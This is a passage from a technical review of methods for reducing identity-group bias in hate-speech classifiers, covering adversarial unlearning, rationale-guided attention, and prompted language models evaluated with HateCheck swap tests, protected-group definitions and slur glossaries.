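Here $\theta$ is the encoder's parameters, $\eta$ is the step size, $L_{\text{tox}}$ and $L_{\text{id}}$ are the errors of the toxicity and identity classifiers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If the correction works, a classifier can still tell from the vectors whether a text is toxic, but not which group it is about.

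Schäfer and colleagues suspected that erasing all information about a group would remove useful evidence, because hate speech targets a group. They therefore separated three levels: whether a comment mentions any group, what kind of group it is (such as a religion), and which of 24 specific groups it is. A positive $\lambda$ makes the encoder unlearn a level, and a negative one makes it learn that level.

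To test whether this helps with unfamiliar groups, they trained BERT on Civil Comments after removing every comment about religion, then measured F1 separately on comments about religion and on all the others. This is a harder test than one that uses templates filled with terms from the training data.

| Training | F1, other comments | F1, comments about religion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.65 | 0.57 |
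| Unlearn whether any group appears | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Unlearn which group it is | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Unlearn the group and its kind, learn whether any appears | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Hide words associated with groups | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The drop to 0.58 in the second row supports Schäfer and colleagues' suspicion that the mere presence of a group is useful evidence. But the layered version they favour did no better on religion than the simple one, which only unlearns the specific group. They conclude that correction improves generalisation, but the gains are only one or two points, and they trained each version once. On nine other datasets, average F1 was 0.61 with ordinary training and 0.60 or 0.61 with the corrected versions.

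The ordinary model's vectors may also have held little information about the 24 groups for the correction to remove. A classifier given these vectors could hardly tell the groups apart, with an average F1 of 0.07, and the correction lowered this only to 0.05.

An adversary needs group labels for its training examples. Here they came from the crowd workers who labelled Civil Comments, so a list of 24 options on a form replaces the list of words. Withholding religion was a fair way to simulate a missing group, but an operator who has no labels for a group can't train an adversary on it. Another model can supply the labels. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) uses a classifier to predict dialect labels, though any mistakes the classifier makes carry over into the correction.

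### Attention guided by human marks

More recently, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) used attention in nearly the opposite way from EAR. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, they trained one of BERT's attention heads to focus on the words that annotators had marked as the reason for a label. The method adds a loss term only for texts labelled offensive or hateful, and it doesn't use an identity-term list.

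The table compares their English model with plain BERT. Each bias measure is an average over groups that gives more weight to the groups with the lowest scores.

| Measure | Plain BERT | Attention guided by marks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.762 | 0.714 |
| BPSN AUC (low when harmless posts about a group score too high) | 0.709 | 0.718 |
| BNSP AUC (low when toxic posts about a group score too low) | 0.757 | 0.835 |

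The model became much better at scoring toxic posts about a group above harmless posts about other subjects, but worse at separating toxic from harmless posts about the same group, the distinction that matters most for someone writing about their own community. This may be because annotators often mark the group's name as part of an attack, so training teaches the model to give weight to the name. Eilertsen and colleagues conclude that their method improves explanations without compromising fairness, which is hard to reconcile with a five-point drop in subgroup AUC.

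They cite EAR but do not compare their method with it. Their method also replaces compiling a list with marking words in thousands of posts, and the bias measures still depend on annotators' labels of which groups each post mentions.

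## Using lists with prompted language models

Rebalancing, penalties and attention methods all change how a classifier is trained, but a general language model can classify text without any such training. An operator writes a prompt that defines hate speech and adds the text to be classified, and the model returns a label, often with a reason. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with training a classifier on examples that annotators have labelled under a written policy.

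Without that dataset, much more depends on the wording of the policy. One annotator's misreading makes little difference among thousands of labels, but a prompt may state each rule only once. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, sort requests for music playlists into categories such as hate and self-harm. It was most accurate when the policy had sections and bullet points, and least accurate when the policy was wordy. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, both gave about 79% accuracy but different labels for some requests.

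An operator who only writes prompts can use an identity-term list to name the protected groups in the definition of hate speech, to fill a glossary that the model consults, or to test the model by swapping one identity term for another. The operator can't use the list to reweight examples or penalise attributions.

### The same sentence about seven groups

HateCheck suits a swap test because most of its frames exist for all seven of its target groups. For *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wenchang Wang and Yue Song used the 421 frames that are identical across the groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. In September 2026, they asked four models from Chinese providers whether each sentence was hate speech and requested a confidence score and a brief reason. The prompt did not define hate speech.

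All four models did well by the usual standard. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless texts labelled correctly, was at least 0.953 on the whole of HateCheck. To look for differences between groups, Wang and Song calculated each group's excess error:

$$\text{excess}(g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(m_{i,g}-\bar{m}_{i,\text{others}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of frames, and $m_{i,g}$ is 1 if the model mislabels frame $i$ when the frame names group $g$, and 0 otherwise. $\bar{m}_{i,\text{others}}$ is the average of $m$ for the other six groups in that frame.

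Suppose a model labels ten hateful frames, with these invented results:

| Frames | Versions the model misses | Contribution to women's excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women only | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | Women and immigrants | 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 |
| 1 | Muslims only | 0 − 1/6 = −0.17 |
| 1 | All seven groups | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 6 | None | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.67, and dividing by ten frames gives an excess of about 17 percentage points. This equals the miss rate for women (30%) minus the average for the other groups (13%).

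The real results for hateful frames were as follows.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Frames where the label depended on the group | Excess misses, women (points) | Excess misses, immigrants (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 | −0.2 |

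Hy4's gap of 8.3 points means that it missed about 27 more sentences about women than about the average other group. The gaps for women in DeepSeek and GLM were smaller but also unlikely to be due to chance. MiniMax had the smallest gap but the lowest balanced accuracy, so a team that chose the most accurate model would not have got the smallest gap.

One of the BERT models that Röttger and colleagues tested in 2020 was also much worse on texts about women. Wang and Song conclude that the weakness is structural, since it has persisted through a complete change of technology. But MiniMax's result suggests that a language model need not have it.

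The models' explanations also differed between groups. Hy4's output described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but the same sentence about trans people as aversion to a group. A search for set phrases found this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 frames where Hy4 missed the version about women but caught versions about other groups, and in 9 of the 16 such frames for DeepSeek.

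A model's stated reason may not be what determined its label, and in this case the reason doesn't match the models' other answers. All four models labelled sentences such as "You are human garbage" as hate speech, which they would not have done if they excluded personal abuse. HateCheck counts these sentences as non-hateful because they target no protected group.

It is debatable whether some of the missed sentences express group hatred. GLM did not flag "I really am just going to murder that woman", which is weaker evidence of group hatred than its counterpart about a trans person, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person while "that trans person" draws attention to an identity. But Hy4 also did not flag "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

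Matching the sentences removed most of the differences in false positives between groups. Over all of HateCheck, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless texts about black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the matched frames, its false-positive rate was 3.6 points higher for black people, or three or four sentences out of 96. Eight of its 13 false positives for black people were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. A team comparing raw rates could have mistaken a problem with reclaimed slurs for a reaction to any mention of black people.

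### Other models and real comments

HateCheck's sentences are artificial and in English, and they have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. The audit also included no Western models. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, covered some of this ground with nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered ten questions about each of up to 5,990 real comments, such as how insulting or dehumanising it was. The researchers then fitted this equation:

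$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}}=\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_k-\beta$$

The left side is the log-odds that a model gives answer $k$ rather than the next less hateful one. On the right, $\theta$ is the comment's hatefulness and $\delta$ is the difficulty of the question, both estimated from human ratings. $\alpha$ is the model's general threshold for rating comments as hateful, $\tau_k$ is the threshold for answer $k$, and $\beta$ adjusts for the group the comment targets. A positive $\beta$ means the model needs stronger evidence to rate comments about that group as hateful.

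Of the 126 adjustments (one for each of 14 groups in each of nine models), 82 differed significantly from zero. All nine models had a lower threshold for comments targeting Muslims, and most also had a lower threshold for comments targeting Jews. The threshold was generally higher for comments targeting gay people.

Uneven treatment is therefore not confined to Chinese models or to templates. But this was not a swap test, and comments about Muslims and gay people differ in more than the group's name. Because the baseline came from human raters, some of the differences may also reflect the raters' leanings. The study used mostly English comments, so neither result is strong evidence about other languages. A team working in Dutch could start from the 85 terms that Bauer and colleagues compiled.

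### Listing protected groups in the definition

Telling the model that sex is a protected characteristic might reduce missed hate against women. Wang and Song tried this by adding HateCheck's definition, which lists ten characteristics including sex and gender identity, to the prompt and running the matched sentences again. The table shows excess misses in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the change.

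| Model and group | Without definition | With definition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4, women | 8.3 | 6.7 | −1.5 (−3.7 to 0.5) |
| DeepSeek, women | 4.4 | 2.6 | −1.8 (−4.1 to 0.5) |
| Hy4, immigrants | 2.9 | 6.7 | +3.8 (1.8 to 6.1) |

The definition did not reliably close the gap for women. It may have helped a little, since the intervals are compatible with both no change and a drop of about four points.

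The definition made Hy4 worse at detecting hate against immigrants. The definition lists national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, although HateCheck includes immigrants among its target groups. Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences that it had caught without the definition, on the grounds that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition". That is a reasonable reading of the prompt. A group left out of a training list may miss out on a correction, but leaving immigrants out of this prompt made detection worse than it was with no definition at all.

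The same thing could happen with a real policy. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) reproduces definitions from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and only YouTube's mentions immigration status.

Melis and colleagues also tested the effect of a list directly. They collected 20 definitions, two written by chatbots and the rest taken from research, platform rules and official documents. They broke these into 14 elements, such as the target, the consequences and the list of protected characteristics, and recombined most of them in uniform wording. Their basic definition described malevolent content motivated by characteristics shared by members of a group. The version with a list added ten examples, from race to health conditions, and ended with "or other characteristics".

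They tested the definitions on three small models released between 2022 and 2024, using 3,901 texts from each of three datasets. The next table gives the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful texts, first for the best definition without a list and then for the same definition with one.

| Model | HateCheck | Learning from the Worst (texts chosen to be difficult) | Measuring Hate Speech (real comments) |
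|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 80.1 → 79.7 | 73.4 → 74.2 | 74.0 → 73.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 78.2 → 76.9 | 55.8 → 56.1 | 77.1 → 77.9 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 76.3 → 75.7 | 64.2 → 63.0 | 75.5 → 75.0 |

The list lowered F1 in six of the nine cases and raised it in three, never by more than 1.3 points. Other additions had larger effects on Mistral's F1. With the list in place, adding a sentence explaining that hate can be implicit raised its score on HateCheck from 76.9 to 80.7. Llama 3's best F1 on HateCheck was 84.8, with no definition, though the researchers suspect that the model had seen the dataset in training.

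These are overall scores, so they can't show whether a list made a model treat groups more evenly.

Melis and colleagues allow lists in definitions but advise against making protected groups the defining criterion, because which groups count as protected varies with law and culture. They prefer to describe the attack as based on "inherent characteristics" that members of a group share. Immigration status is a hard case for that wording too, since it isn't obviously inherent. It is probably safest to combine a general description with an explicitly open list, name any group the operator already knows it wants to protect, and repeat the swap test after every change to the prompt.

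### Defining reclaimed use

A list of protected groups doesn't specify how a model should treat reclaimed slurs, so an operator might also define reclaimed use. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) compared prompts with and without definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. They used the 300 texts that Chance and colleagues had asked community members to label.

The definitions raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two moderation systems, OpenAI's Omni-Moderation and Google's ShieldGemma, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. The researchers could not add definitions to two other moderation systems, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Even with definitions, only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than labeling every text as reclaimed, which would have been right about 59% of the time.

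Some of the improvement came from flagging less overall. With the added text, ShieldGemma's average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but it also became more likely to miss real abuse.

The definitions also changed the reasons that models gave. Without definitions, models mentioned details such as emoji, playfulness or LGBTQ identity, but when given them, they repeated the prompt's terms, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", for all three slurs. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the most typical words in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. A moderator can't assume that a model applied a definition correctly just because its explanation uses the definition's vocabulary.

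### Giving the model a glossary

Unlike a definition, which applies to every text, a glossary can supply information only when one of its terms appears. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) built glossaries of derogatory terms for English, French and Greek. Each entry describes a term's offensive and harmless meanings and names the characteristic it targets, such as religion or disability. One Greek entry is for a word that means "sister" or "nun" but is also a slur for gay men.

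The researchers started with words that Wiktionary marks as derogatory, offensive or vulgar. They removed general insults and other terms that don't demean a group, which left 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek entries. People filtered the Greek terms, while Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, did most of the filtering for English and French and wrote the descriptions for all three languages. Two legal experts checked every Greek entry and a tenth of the English and French ones, and were satisfied with over 90% of the results.

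The system works in four steps:

1. A program reduces the words in a text to their dictionary forms and looks for glossary terms.
2. For each match, a language model reads the text and the glossary entry, works out which meaning applies, and decides whether the use is hateful.
3. Separately, the model judges the whole text without the glossary.
4. If either check finds hate, the system flags the text and gives an explanation, merging the two if both checks found hate.

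To evaluate the system, 18 people from organisations concerned with online safety and digital rights labelled 1,600 tweets, with three people reading each one. The table compares both the model without the glossary and the full system against the majority label. The open models were small versions of Llama, including one adapted for Greek.

| Language and model | Precision, model alone → with glossary | Recall | F1 |
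|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.76 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.90 |
| English, Llama | 0.87 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| French, Claude | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.86 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| French, Llama | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.81 |
| Greek, Claude | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.83 |
| Greek, Llama | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.80 → 0.84 |

The glossary helped the system find more hateful tweets in every case, with little loss of precision except for the English Llama model. The glossary check alone found only about 30% to 36% of the hateful tweets, so it can only supplement the model's general judgement.

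The comparison favours the glossary in two ways. The system flags a tweet if either check does, so any second check could raise recall, even without a glossary. The baseline prompt also excluded slurs unless they were aimed at a person or group because of identity, while the researchers' definition of hate speech includes some slurs used in other ways. Liartis and colleagues report that asking the baseline to look for derogatory terms improved it slightly, but not enough to match the full system. They give no figures for that version, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the information in the glossary.

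The same annotators rated the system's explanations out of five. With Claude, the average scores for content were 4.2 for English, 4.5 for French and 3.4 for Greek. With Llama, they were 3.9, 4.4 and 3.2. The Greek scores were lower partly because false positives led to explanations of hate that wasn't there. The annotators did not rate explanations from the model-only baseline, so the ratings don't show that the glossary improved the explanations.

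A glossary can also be out of date. Liartis and colleagues found that Wiktionary often did not reflect recent reclaimed uses, so some of the descriptions based on it treated those uses as derogatory. They corrected entries where they could and told the model to allow for reclaimed language.

The opposite problem arises when an everyday word such as "snowflake" becomes an insult. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) searched for such words among 21,263 entries from nine existing word lists. Checking dictionary definitions and how often each word appeared in old newspapers and recent posts left 2,503 words with both a derogatory and a neutral meaning. Filtering for words whose meaning had shifted left only 19, with 117 meanings between them. A plain list of strings can't distinguish those meanings, and a glossary can do so only if someone adds the new ones.

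Liartis and colleagues' glossaries contain slurs and other derogatory terms, not neutral names such as "Muslim" or "woman". They can help a model recognise an obscure insult, but they don't address false positives on "I am gay" or missed attacks that use only ordinary group names. The format could suit ambiguous identity terms, with an entry for "straight" or "black" that distinguishes the group from the word's other meanings. Anyone trying this would need to run identity swaps with and without the entries, because extra text about a group might change how the model classifies sentences that name it.
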